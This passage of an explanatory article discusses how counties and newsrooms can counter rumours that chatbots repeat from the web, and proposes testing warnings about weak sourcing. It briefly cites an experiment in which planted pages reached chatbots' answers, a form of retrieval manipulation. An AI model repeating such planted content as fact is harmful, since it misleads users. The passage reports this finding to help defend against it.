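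The county should also submit the page to search engines, a step that seemed to help planted pages reach chatbots' answers in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. Submitting it doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use the page, as RÚV's absence from the Icelandic answers shows.

Newsrooms can prepare in a similar way by keeping explainers on recurring accusations and adding local facts when a new version appears. Their incentive to do so shrinks if readers stay with the chatbot instead of visiting news sites. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, premium publishers' traffic from Google search was a median of 10% lower than a year earlier, according to a survey that Xu and colleagues cite.

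Until someone publishes a reliable page, the best a search product can do is tell the user that there isn't one. Google's warning about poor search results appeared only rarely, and it disappeared in 2024. A chatbot is better placed to give such a warning because it has already read the pages. The Icelandic service's model did something like this when its vetted articles didn't cover a question.

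Researchers could test a more specific warning by giving people the same answer about a new rumor with and without a note on its sources. In the Marlow case, the note might explain that all ten pages making the accusation repeat one website's story, and that the only official account is a short statement from the county.
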